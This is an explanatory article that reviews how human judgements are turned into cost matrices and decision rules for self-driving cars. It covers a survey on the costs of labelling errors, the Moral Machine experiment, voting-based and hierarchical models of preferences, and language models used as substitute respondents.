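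In the scene they published, the researchers noticed only marginal differences between the different groups' labelled images, but the decision rule missed 73 more people with the outside group's costs than with the passenger group's. The counts have no confidence intervals, and a different few hundred respondents might have produced a different gap.

### Why the more cautious groups missed more people

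The outside group rated overlooking a person as more serious than the passenger group did, and women rated it as more serious than men did. However, the costs from the outside group and from women led to more overlooked people.

Chan and colleagues explain this by the rest of the matrix. Whether the software reports a person depends on the costs in the human column, for overlooking a person, and on those in the human row, for seeing a person who isn't there. The outside group and women set higher costs in both. A higher cost in the row makes the software less likely to report a person, which can cancel out the higher cost in the column. They conclude that setting high costs throughout weakened the protection of people, an effect that respondents who wanted a careful car probably did not foresee.

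This is correct, but it doesn't identify which costs were responsible. Raising every cost by the same factor doesn't change the decisions, so the costs in the row must have risen by a larger factor than those in the column. That isn't true for person and road, where the outside group's cost was twice the passenger group's for a false alarm but six times as high for a missed person. Based on this pair alone, the outside group's software should find more people than the passenger group's.

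The two-class formula gives the probability above which the software reports a person when only one other label is possible. The thresholds in the table were calculated from the published averages and are not given by Chan and colleagues. If the costs were equal, each threshold would be 50%.

| Person against | Passenger group | Men | Women | Outside group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 9% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
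| Flat (sidewalk, open terrain) | 28% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Info (traffic lights, signs) | 44% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Static (buildings, plants, poles) | 26% | 27% | 30% | 28% |
| Dynamic (vehicles, bicycles) | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

For road, sidewalk and signs, women and the outside group have the lower thresholds, as their concern for pedestrians would suggest, but for vehicles they have the higher ones. With the outside group's costs, the software needs a 70% probability of a person before it chooses "person" over "vehicle", a higher threshold than equal costs would give. The four groups rank in the same order by vehicle threshold as by number of overlooked people, from the passenger group with the fewest to the outside group with the most.

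Suppose the network gives a patch of the image a 60% probability of showing a person and a 40% probability of showing a vehicle. With the outside group's costs, the expected cost is 3,162 × 0.4 = 1,265 for reporting a person and 1,380 × 0.6 = 828 for reporting a vehicle, so the software reports a vehicle. With the passenger group's costs, the expected costs are 605 for a person and 908 for a vehicle, so it reports a person.

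The difference comes almost entirely from the false alarm, where the car mistakes a vehicle for a person. The outside group rated this error about twice as bad as the passenger group did. Perhaps people who imagine themselves on the street worry about a car that misjudges the traffic around it. The gap on the slider is only a third of a step, but each step multiplies the cost by ten.

The software probably often confuses people and vehicles in these images. Pedestrians often stand between or behind parked cars. The survey's grouping counts a rider as human and a bicycle as dynamic, so the software has to draw a border between the two groups through every cyclist. If a high threshold moves that border far enough into a small, distant rider, less than half of the rider is labelled human and the rider counts as overlooked. Chan and colleagues do not report which labels the overlooked people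 received, so the vehicle explanation fits the order of the groups, but that order does not prove it.

#### When all six labels are available

The thresholds for buildings and vehicles stay the same when the software can choose among all six labels. The thresholds of 3% and 9% for road do not. Suppose that a patch is 90% likely to be road and 10% likely to be a person, and that the network rules out everything else. With the outside group's costs, three of the expected costs are:

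- Road: 323,594 × 0.1 = 32,359
- Person: 10,715 × 0.9 = 9,644
- Info: 933 × 0.9 + 5,012 × 0.1 = 1,341

When the software can't decide between road and a person, it reports a traffic light or sign, even though the network is certain there isn't one. Respondents had rated mistaking road for a sign as fairly minor, and mistaking a person for a sign as less than disastrous, perhaps because a car wouldn't drive into a sign either. Each judgement is reasonable, but together they make a sign the safest guess.

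With the outside group's costs, this continues until the probability of a person reaches 58%. The software then reports a vehicle until the probability passes 78%, when it reports a person. The passenger group's costs have the same effect, except that the software reports a person from 64%. The outside group's extreme cost for mistaking a person for road therefore stops the software from reporting road when the probability of a person is only 0.3%, but doesn't make it report a person instead.

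This second mechanism also helps explain why the outside group's costs missed more people than the passenger group's. It doesn't explain the difference between women and men, because the women's threshold in this situation is 65% and the men's is 70%. The vehicle threshold remains the better candidate for explaining that difference.

Where these matrices found more people than equal costs did, the likely reason is the static group. Buildings and vegetation are behind many of the people in street photographs, and against them all four groups have a threshold of 26 to 30%, compared with 50% under equal costs. Sidewalks probably contribute too. The software may have lost some people next to cars, where equal costs would require only 50%.

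#### What counts as overlooking a person

The count of overlooked people treats every wrong label alike. A pedestrian counts as overlooked whether the software mistakes most of them for road or for a car. The respondents saw a large difference between these errors, and the outside group rated mistaking a pedestrian for road as more than 200 times as serious as mistaking one for a car. One respondent commented that confusing various static or dynamic objects matters less, since the car should be programmed to swerve in any case.

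By that standard, the outside group may have got roughly what it asked for. Its costs make the software very unlikely to mistake a person for road. They do allow it to mistake a person for a vehicle or a sign, but the car would keep its distance from those too. The car would be worse at predicting how a mislabelled pedestrian will move, but the survey did not cover that, and the software can't account for concerns missing from the ratings.

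A fairer comparison would count the people labelled as road separately from those labelled as something the car would avoid. Given the published thresholds, the outside group's costs should result in fewer people labelled as road than the passenger group's, even though they did worse on the total.

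## How much detail the survey's respondents could handle

The survey's six groups required 30 costs, compared with 342 for all 19 Cityscapes classes. Using all 19 would also have made each question longer, with 18 sliders for every marked object instead of five. The average respondent set roughly 50 sliders, about a seventh of the 342 needed to cover all 19 classes once.

### What merging the classes hides

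The network still produces probabilities for all 19 classes, so the 30 costs have to fill the large matrix. In 2019, Chan and colleagues copied the cost for each pair of groups to every pair of classes in them. With the survey's groups, this method fills 250 of the 342 cells. Respondents did not rate the other 92, of which 56 are for confusions within a group and 36 involve sky.

Bicycles and trucks are both in the dynamic group, so mistaking a bicycle for road has the same cost as mistaking a truck for road, although the first error mainly endangers a cyclist and the second mainly endangers the car's passenger. Chan and colleagues cite a European Commission expert group that would let cars behave differently around vulnerable people such as cyclists and wheelchair users. That would require separate classes for these people, and each new class would make the survey longer.

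The matrix also can't use some of the detail that respondents did consider. A pedestrian in a photograph may be directly ahead of the car or far away on a sidewalk, and a sensible person would rate overlooking the one ahead as worse. But the decision rule has one cost for mistaking a person for road, wherever the person is, so the average mixes the two judgements. Separate costs for three distances would solve this but require 90 numbers instead of 30.

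### What respondents found difficult

At the end of the survey, Chan and colleagues asked people how complicated they had found it, from 1 (very simple) to 5 (extremely complicated). The 412 people who answered gave an average rating of 3.04, close to the option labelled "challenging", with a standard deviation of 0.88. This may understate the difficulty, because more than 100 participants gave no rating and anyone who gave up early would not have reached the question.

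The written comments are more informative, although the researchers don't report how many people made each complaint. One respondent found it hard to tell which slider to move to make the answer fit the other classes. Another wrote that "School grades or grading from 1 to 10 would be easier." Others had trouble with the reference values or the wording. One person "struggled to empathize with an AI" and wondered what information it gets from dynamic objects. Two said they understood the questions, or their own views, only after answering several.

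Chan and colleagues explain these difficulties with cognitive load theory, which is based on the fact that people can hold only a few things in mind at once. Intrinsic load comes from the task itself. For each of the five errors, a respondent has to work out what the car would do next, who might get hurt and how badly. Extraneous load comes from the presentation, such as unfamiliar sliders and units. Better design can reduce extraneous load without losing any information, but reducing intrinsic load usually means asking respondents for less or teaching them more beforehand.

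When the two loads together are too high, people use rules of thumb. For example, a respondent might see a pedestrian and push all five sliders to the maximum without considering each error. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) describes a related problem: people often judge how important something is and ignore how much of it is at stake.

Chan and colleagues did not measure how many people set all five sliders to the same value, though the individual answers would show this. Not everyone can have done so, because the outside group's average costs for overlooking a person ranged from about 1,400 to 324,000, depending on what the software mistook the person for.

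### How the survey's design affects the costs

#### Powers of ten

To justify the scale's powers of ten, Chan and colleagues cite their 2019 study, which used such costs but did not argue for them. The mathematics suggests a reason. A segmentation network gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities with an exponential function. If only person and road are possible, the software reports a person when

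score(person) − score(road) > ln( c(person,road) / c(road,person) )

Making a missed person ten times as costly lowers the right-hand side by 2.3, whatever the cost was before, whereas adding a fixed amount has less effect as the cost grows. If respondents' grades from 1 to 10 were used directly as costs, the threshold for reporting a person instead of road could never fall below 1/11, or about 9%. With the outside group's costs, it is 3%.

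Chan and colleagues wanted to show respondents the costs that the software would use, so they did not use a hidden conversion of each grade into a power of ten. With such a conversion, respondents would not have known that one grade higher meant ten times as bad.

Grades would probably also have produced different answers. Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, asked people to compare conditions such as blindness with being both blind and deaf. Some questions used a rating scale, and others asked how many times as bad one condition was as the other. Relative to the more serious condition, the less serious one seemed least bad with the "how many times" question and worst with the rating scale. If this carries over to labelling errors, a simple rating scale would narrow the gap in judged severity between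 a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

#### Averaging

The published costs appear to come from averaging slider positions, and therefore exponents. Suppose one person rates missing a pedestrian at 100 and another at 1,000,000. The exponents are 2 and 6, which average to 4, so the combined cost is 10,000. The ordinary average of the two ratings is about 500,000. If both people rate a false alarm at 10,000, the threshold for reporting a person is 50% when the exponents are averaged and 2% when the ratings are.

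Averaging exponents keeps people who give large numbers from pulling the result towards their own view. If someone multiplies all their answers by ten, every average rises by the same factor and the car's decisions stay the same. This protection is only partial in this survey, because each respondent rated a random selection of objects. Someone who tends to give high numbers and sees three pedestrians but no road raises the costs of missing a person without raising the cost of a false alarm on the road.

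Ordinary averages would not necessarily protect pedestrians better. If a quarter of the outside group rated the false alarm at 1,000,000, the group's ordinary average for the false alarm would be at least 250,000. The cost of mistaking a person for road could not exceed 1,000,000, which is at most four times that average, so the threshold would be at least 20%.

#### The ceiling

The scale's maximum of 1,000,000 seems to have limited many answers. For mistaking a person for road, women's average slider position was 5.65 out of 6. Since the slider had only whole-number positions, at least 65% of their answers must have been at the maximum. For the outside group, the share was at least 51%.

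Some of the people who chose the maximum might have gone higher if the scale had allowed it. If all the outside group's answers at the maximum had been one step higher, the cost would have been at least 98 times that of the false alarm instead of 30 times, and the threshold would have fallen from 3% to 1%. But the maximum was labelled "fatal", and people who chose it for that word may not have meant that the outcome was a million times as bad.

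Fang, Su and Wu (2025) found a similar effect in a study of health spending, *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*. They asked 500 Chinese adults how many patients one treatment would have to help to be as valuable as another. The answers depended partly on the highest number offered, and people tended to pick the larger numbers in each drop-down list.

#### The reference mistake and the photographs

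Respondents rated every error against mistaking a car for a bus. This reference cancels out when the software compares two costs, but only if people think of it as equally serious each time. A respondent who first pictures a harmless mix-up, and later a car wrongly predicting how a bus will pull out, is rating errors on two different scales. The reference is also so minor that the errors of most interest are thousands of times worse, and few people have experience judging such large multiples.

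Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the outside group had to take an additional mental step because all the photographs were taken from inside a car. The two groups' tasks therefore differed in difficulty as well as perspective. If the extra effort led people to use rougher rules of thumb, it could explain part of the difference between the groups' costs.

Respondents also never saw the consequences of their answers, so they had no chance to correct them.

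### Whether people would give the same answers again

Chan and colleagues do not report asking anyone the same question on two occasions, so it is unclear how stable the answers were. The best evidence on stability comes from studies of medical decisions, where researchers have repeated their questions.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of two studies, 52 participants saw six pairs of patients repeatedly in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants departed from their usual choice less than 1% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, but 12 to 14% of the time for the three controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

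People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the reason for those departures. They changed their minds most often when their other answers implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims.

The same research group repeated the experiment with 404 people over three to five sessions. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues report that participants changed 6 to 20% of their answers on average, depending on the pair. People who weighed more of the patients' characteristics were less consistent. Some participants relied increasingly on the one characteristic that mattered most to them, but their choices alone can't show whether they had worked out what they believed or were just tired. This matters for a survey in which people say they understood the task only towards the end, because their later answers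 may be better considered or only simpler.

Choosing one of two patients is much easier than setting five sliders. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* (2025), by Moolla, Schneider and colleagues, is a closer comparison. In it, 220 Germans ranked nine aspects of health and wellbeing and gave each a weight from 0 to 100, then did the same two weeks later. Only 42% put the same aspect first both times.

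Respondents also said whether the worst possible health was better or worse than being dead, and then placed the better of the two on a numerical scale. Their choices were moderately consistent between the two occasions, with an agreement score of 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The numbers derived from the scale were barely consistent, scoring 0.12 on a similar measure. But the group's average weights were similar on both occasions.

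This suggests that an average cost matrix can be reliable even if individual answers are unstable. Each cost in the comparison of passengers and outside road users is based on roughly 400 answers, so many random errors will cancel out. A matrix based on one car owner's answers would be much less reliable. Averaging can't remove errors that most respondents share, such as those from the wording or the photographs. Random errors also don't cancel at the top of the scale, because a respondent whose true answer is the maximum, a million times as bad, can only err by answering too low.

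### Ways to make the task easier

Chan and colleagues suggest several improvements but have not tested them. One is to show respondents maps of the pedestrians the software would find or miss using the costs those respondents set. The outside group might then have noticed that setting high costs everywhere led the software to miss more people.

Health research gives some reason to think that people would use this feedback. In a time trade-off, people say how many years of life they would give up to avoid poor health. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* explains that someone who considers ten years with frequent headaches as good as seven healthy years values a year with headaches at 0.7 of a healthy year. In *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, researchers asked people to confirm the values derived from their answers for six health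 states. The median respondent changed three of them, although this doesn't prove that the revised values are better.

If the survey showed detections, respondents would adjust the costs until one network's results looked acceptable. A better network might give very different results with the same costs, so researchers would have to repeat the survey whenever the software changed substantially. The maps also show who the network missed, but not who would have been hurt.

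#### Comparing errors in pairs

Another option is to show two errors side by side and ask which is worse. Researchers already use this method in large surveys to obtain disability weights, which rate the severity of a disease or injury from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death). A panel of ten health experts produced the first large global set in the 1990s. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the later sets draw on answers from more than 60,000 members of the public.

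Haagsma and Charalampous (2024), in *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands*, used this method with 3,994 people. They fitted a probit model, which estimates how far apart two conditions are in severity from how often people disagree about which is worse. If half of respondents consider A worse than B, the model rates the two as equally bad. If 84% do, it rates them one unit apart. A further calculation converts these units into disability weights.

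The survey's 30 errors make 435 possible pairs, and each respondent could judge a dozen. But asking which of two errors is worse works poorly when everyone agrees. Almost everybody would say that mistaking a person for road is worse than the reverse, whether they think it is ten times as bad or ten thousand times, so their answers give little information about the ratio that the car's decision depends on.

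To measure how much worse people consider one error than another, researchers would have to ask about quantities, such as how many needless emergency stops would be as bad as one missed pedestrian. This is a version of the person trade-off that Fang and colleagues used. They thought asking for the number directly was too demanding, so they first had people choose between two programmes, then repeatedly narrowed the range, and asked for an exact figure only at the end. A survey on cars could first ask people whether 1,000 needless stops are worse than one missed pedestrian, then ask about 100 if they say yes, or 10,000 if they say no.

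Breaking the task into steps did not make all the answers reliable. When Fang and colleagues repeated their survey with 242 people two weeks later, agreement was below 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) for the treatments with the largest benefits. The order in which people saw the treatments made no significant difference.

#### Practice and simulation

Respondents' comments suggest that a few practice questions would help. Chan and colleagues could look for a learning effect by comparing respondents' early and late answers. Practice probably wouldn't remove all inconsistency, because participants in the kidney studies still changed their minds about close cases after several sessions.

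Chan and colleagues also recommend driving simulations, in which people would see how fast the car is moving and what happens after it mislabels something. This would leave them less to imagine. But participants can't sit through thousands of uneventful drives to experience how rarely an error leads to a crash, so researchers would still have to explain the probabilities.

#### Asking for fewer numbers

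A simpler survey could ask only how bad it is to overlook each type of object, whatever the software mistakes it for. That would require six numbers instead of 30 for six classes, or 19 instead of 342 for 19 classes. The software would then multiply each class's probability by its number from the survey and report the class with the highest result. The maximum likelihood rule works the same way, but it sets the numbers by how rare each class is.

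This would also prevent the software from reporting a traffic sign when the network's probability is split between road and a person. Suppose that overlooking a person is 30 times as bad as overlooking road, and the network gives a 90% probability of road, 10% of a person and 0% of a sign. Multiplying each probability by the cost of overlooking that object gives 0.9 for road, 3 for a person and 0 for a sign, so the software reports a person.

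The drawback is that respondents could no longer say that some ways of overlooking a pedestrian are worse than others, a distinction that mattered greatly to the outside group.

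## The Moral Machine: from paired choices to a decision rule

The Moral Machine, a website that MIT Media Lab researchers built and launched in June 2016, asked people to choose between two outcomes of a crash instead of rating how bad each one was. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions, compared with 5,045 answers in Chan and colleagues' survey. Because the choices concern who should die in a crash, they are relevant to outcome costs but not to confusion costs, which depend on how bad a labelling error is.

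### Two outcomes on a screen

Each screen showed a self-driving car whose brakes had suddenly failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Respondents clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members from a set of 20 characters, including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The scenarios included no injuries and no uncertainty about who would die.

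Each session had 13 dilemmas. Two focused on each of six factors (species, number of characters, age, gender, fitness and social status), and the remaining one was completely random. The website also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

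About 2.3 million people from 233 countries and territories took part, in ten languages. They chose to visit the website themselves, and 492,921 of them also filled in a survey about themselves. Awad and colleagues think the sample resembles the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to buy driverless cars first. They warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive evidence of what society wants.

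### The average marginal component effect

Awad and colleagues summarised the choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE). For age, the AMCE is the probability that respondents spare a group when it is the younger one, minus the probability that they spare it when it is the older one, averaged over the dilemmas' other features.

If respondents spare the younger group in 745 of 1,000 dilemmas that set a younger group against an older one, the younger group has a 74.5% chance of survival and the older group 25.5%. The AMCE is 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49, the value the researchers found for age. This simple difference is enough to isolate the effect of age because the website assigned the other features at random, so younger groups were no more likely than older ones to be crossing legally or to be in the path of the car.

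The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents had weaker preferences for sparing pedestrians crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, meaning respondents chose it about 53% of the time. The website offered no way to ask for equal treatment. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) attribute the apparent preference for unequal treatment to this type of forced choice.

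None of the six personal characteristics in the survey, such as gender, income or political views, reversed the direction of any preference. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues compared the nine effects across the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- **Western:** North America and many European countries
- **Eastern:** countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
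- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong one for sparing women. All three clusters favoured sparing people who crossed legally to a similar extent, though respondents in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing. A carmaker that wanted to follow these preferences would have to decide whether a car should switch decision rules when it crosses a border.

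### Why the effect is not a cost

An AMCE measures how reliably people prefer one outcome to another, not how much worse they consider the other. If all respondents chose to save a child over an adult, the AMCE would be 1 whether they thought the child's death slightly worse or a thousand times worse. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) criticises a study of kidney allocation for a similar confusion. It argues that if people have a 0.9 probability of preferring a young patient to an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient has nine times the value to society.

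Setting the costs also requires knowing how many deaths of one kind are as bad as one death of another. Only one of the 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session, the random one, could show whether a respondent would, for example, let two elderly people die to save one child. In the dilemmas about age, gender, fitness, status and species, both groups were the same size. In those about number, the larger group contained the same characters as the smaller group, plus some extra ones.

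The AMCE also depends on which dilemmas the researchers show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect of age is 0.60 when pedestrians are crossing legally and 0.30 when they aren't. The average is 0.45 if half the dilemmas are of each type, but 0.57 if 90% of them show legal crossings. Awad and colleagues showed some types of crossing more often than others, and corrected for this by weighting all types equally. Equal weighting makes the nine effects easier to compare, but legal and illegal crossings aren't equally common on real streets.

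Awad and colleagues describe a more striking example in their supplement. The original dilemmas always set younger against older and men against women. The researchers later added a small number in which both groups were the same type, and left these out of the main results. They calculate that if such dilemmas made up half of the total, five of the nine effects would be half as large. For age, each group survives half the time when both are equally old, so the younger group's survival rate would be the average of 74.5% and 50%, or 62.25%, and the older group's would be 37.75%. The AMCE would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 even though no respondent had changed their mind.

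Even a perfect measure of these preferences would not set most of the costs in a car's decision rule. The website's questions did not cover injuries, damage, delay or needless braking, and respondents always knew exactly who was in the road and who would die. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

### A model for every voter

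Noothigattu and colleagues, including Awad and two other creators of the Moral Machine website, turned the choices into a working decision rule. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the website's purpose as purely descriptive. That purpose is in tension with using the data to build a decision rule, which matters for whether anyone should do so.

Their method starts by describing each possible outcome x as a list of 23 numbers. These count the victims of each of the 20 types and in total, and record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter i has a list of weights, β, one for each number. The utility of an outcome to this voter, meaning how acceptable they find it, is the sum of the numbers multiplied by their weights:

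utility of x = β(i) · x

People don't always choose the option with the higher utility, so the model adds random variation. The probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

P(x preferred to z) = Φ( β(i) · x − β(i) · z )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any difference in utility into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 84% and a difference of −1 gives 16%. This is a probit model, the type Haagsma and Charalampous used to derive disability weights. The software searches for the weights that make the voter's choices most probable.

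The next step averages the weights of all N voters:

β(average) = (β(1) + β(2) + … + β(N)) / N

When the car faces a dilemma, it uses the averaged weights to compute the utility of each available outcome and chooses the one with the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this rule only for dilemmas that the car can't avoid and the law doesn't settle.

#### One dilemma worked through

Suppose the car will kill two elderly men crossing on a red light if it stays on course, and one girl crossing legally if it swerves. The table gives invented weights for three voters and leaves out features that don't matter here. Negative numbers represent bad outcomes. The positive weight for a red light means the voter finds the deaths somewhat more acceptable if the victims were crossing illegally.

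| | Voter A | Voter B | Voter C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each girl killed | −2.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Each elderly man killed | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Victims crossing on red | +0.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Utility of staying | −0.4 | −2.0 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Utility of swerving | −2.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Probability of choosing to stay | 99% | 16% | 21% | 58% |

For voter A, staying has a utility of 2 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = −0.4. With the averaged weights, staying has a utility of 2 × (−0.8) + 0.2 = −1.4 and swerving has a utility of −1.6, so the car stays on course and kills the two men.

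Two of the three voters would probably have swerved. The average of their three probabilities of staying is 45%, so a vote would most likely have favoured swerving instead. Voter A's choice wins because A's weights are further from zero. In this model, people who choose very consistently have large weights, so averaging gives them more influence. A cost matrix of large numbers dominated the average in the same way.

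Unlike the AMCE, the averaged weights can be used as costs. With the signs reversed, a girl's death has a cost of 1.6 and an elderly man's 0.8, so one girl counts as much as two elderly men before accounting for the red light. But this equivalence depends on treating two deaths as exactly twice as bad as one. It also comes mostly from dilemmas with groups of equal size, in which nobody had to choose between one girl and two men.

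#### What the test measured

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted weights for 1,303,778 voters from 18,254,285 choices. To check how much averaging had distorted the result, they compared the averaged model's choice with the outcome of a vote among the individual models on 3,000 dilemmas. They estimated each vote by drawing voters at random and used the Borda count, which gives each option points for its position in a voter's ranking. The two methods agreed on 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten, so conflicts like the one in the table seem to be rare in the real data.

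This test shows that the average summarises the individual models well, but it doesn't show that those models describe the voters well. The average voter made only about 14 choices, fewer than the 23 weights the model needed. With so few choices, many sets of weights usually fit a person's answers perfectly. When the researchers tried their method on 20 simulated voters whose true weights they knew, the learned weights produced the right collective decision in 84.3% of cases after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100. They accept that 14 may be too few for accurate models of individual voters and point to later work that eases the problem by assuming all voters' weights come from a common distribution.

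They also proved that once a single averaged model of this type stands in for everyone, the choice of voting rule no longer matters, because the Borda count and the other common rules all choose the option with the highest average utility. The car only has to compare a few sums, which is fast enough for an emergency. It therefore minimises a cost rather than holding a vote, as in Goodall's formula, but treats every outcome as certain.

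The researchers mention a smaller project with better-informed voters. A few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, judged which organisations should receive donated food. Many of them answered up to 100 comparisons, and models built from their answers predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. Asking a small representative group for 100 careful answers each might be more useful for setting a car's costs than asking anyone who visits a website for 14 quick ones.

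### Learning from other people in the group

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) dealt with the shortage of answers per voter by assuming that people in the same country or culture have similar values. Under this assumption, each person's answers also provide some information about the others.

Their model first reduces the number of weights. It replaces the characters with more general features, such as female, elderly or doctor. A female doctor then counts as both female and a doctor, and needs no weight of her own. This turns 24 numbers per outcome into 18. The utility of an outcome is again a weighted sum, this time over the people the car saves:

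u = w · (features of those saved)

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay)

The second formula does the same job as Φ in the voting system and has a similar shape. The new part is an assumption about where each person's weights come from:

w(i) ~ Normal( w(group), Σ(group) )

Here w(group) contains the average weights of the group, which Kim and colleagues call its norm. Σ(group) describes how widely members differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, someone who cares a lot about saving babies probably also cares about saving pregnant women. The software uses a hierarchical Bayesian model to estimate the group's weights and every member's weights at the same time.

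In the dilemma with the girl and the two elderly men, suppose the group's weights are 0.9 for a young person, 0.3 for a female, 0.4 for an elderly person and −0.1 for anyone crossing on red. Staying saves the girl, with a utility of 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2. Swerving saves the men, with a utility of 2 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. So U is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and a typical member of the group has a 35% probability of swerving.

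Now suppose that one respondent's own 13 answers suggest a weight of 2.1 for young people. Taken alone, this would put the probability of swerving at 14%. But 13 answers are weak evidence. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, and weights in the group typically vary by 0.5 around the average of 0.9, the best combined estimate is

(0.9/0.5² + 2.1/1²) / (1/0.5² + 1/1²) = 5.7/5 = 1.14

This treats both sources of information as normally distributed, which is only approximately true in the full model. The probability of swerving is then 30%. If the respondent gave many more answers, the estimate would move towards 2.1.

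Kim and colleagues tested the idea by fitting the hierarchical model to eight answers from each respondent and predicting the other five. Its predictions became more accurate as they increased the number of respondents, drawn from a set of 10,000, from 4 to 128. Adding respondents didn't improve the predictions of a model that treated each person separately. Response times in a sample of 1,727 Americans also fit the hierarchical model, since people took longer over dilemmas for which its prediction was close to 50%.

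This approach improves predictions on average, but it pulls the estimates for unusual people towards their group. Someone with a rare and firmly held view will look more conventional than they are, especially after only 13 answers. The estimates also depend on the choice of group. Kim and colleagues used 99 Danes as an example, but the same people would have slightly different weights if grouped by age or religion. Kim and colleagues don't explain how to combine people's weights into one decision and refer to the voting system for that step.

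### Training a driving policy on two people's preferences

A more recent method leaves out explicit weights for victims. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a neural network to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when braking can no longer prevent a crash. They showed people two possible courses of action and asked which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each action a score R so that

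P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the formula Kim and colleagues used, except that a neural network's score replaces the weighted sum. The driving network then learned by trial and error to choose actions with high rewards. The reward model supplied 70% of each reward, and fixed safety rules supplied the other 30%. Chatbot developers use much the same technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

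The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. In the tests, the network chose the action that minimised pedestrian casualties only 42.5% of the time. When they removed the human feedback and trained the network on a reward they defined themselves, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and that the network learned this preference accurately.

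The evidence for that conclusion is thin. All the preferences came from two students, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge. Even if only 22% of the population favoured self-sacrifice, two people chosen at random would both favour it about 5% of the time. Asking the two students about more scenarios would reveal more about their own preferences but not about anyone else's. If they disagreed, nobody could tell which of them was unusual.

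It isn't clear that the network learned even these two people's views. It never swerved left, although that was the correct action in half of the 200 scenarios. A bias against intervening could explain why it often stayed on course, but not why it swerved right and never left. A fault in training seems at least as likely, and Mbrice and colleagues report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the raters' answers. Always swerving left would have scored 50% over the full set. The two accuracy figures may not be directly comparable, since 42.5% is exactly 17 of the 40 test scenarios but 90.3% isn't a whole number of them.

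The study shows a practical drawback of the method. Anyone can look up how a rule values a passenger against a pedestrian if it uses a cost matrix or a list of weights, but with a reward model, researchers can find this out only by testing many scenarios, which makes it harder to tell a moral preference from a technical error.

### Language models as substitute respondents

Surveys are slow and expensive, and many respondents answer only a few questions. Some researchers have therefore tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, give the same answers as people. If they did, researchers could use a model to get answers to thousands of questions about crashes or labelling errors.

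Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 versions of language models. He calculated the nine AMCEs for each and measured their distance from the human values:

D = √( Σ (AMCE of the model − AMCE of humans)² ), summed over the nine factors

Larger models were closer to people, but only slowly so. With ten times as many parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), a model's distance from people was only about 21% smaller. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model 1,000 times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially the smaller ones. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't cover the strongest current ones.

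The distance has the same weakness as the AMCEs it uses, so a model could match all nine human averages without weighing one child's death against two adults' deaths the way people do. Takemoto also notes that nobody has established what a given reduction in distance means in practice, and that the human averages mostly reflect Western respondents.

To be useful for setting costs, a language model's answers must also match the strength of human preferences, not just their direction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, notes that models tend to express human preferences in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. If 55% of people choose the majority outcome in one comparison and 90% do in another, the voting system's formula can treat the second preference as stronger. If a language model gives the majority answer every time in both comparisons, its answers no longer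 show that difference.

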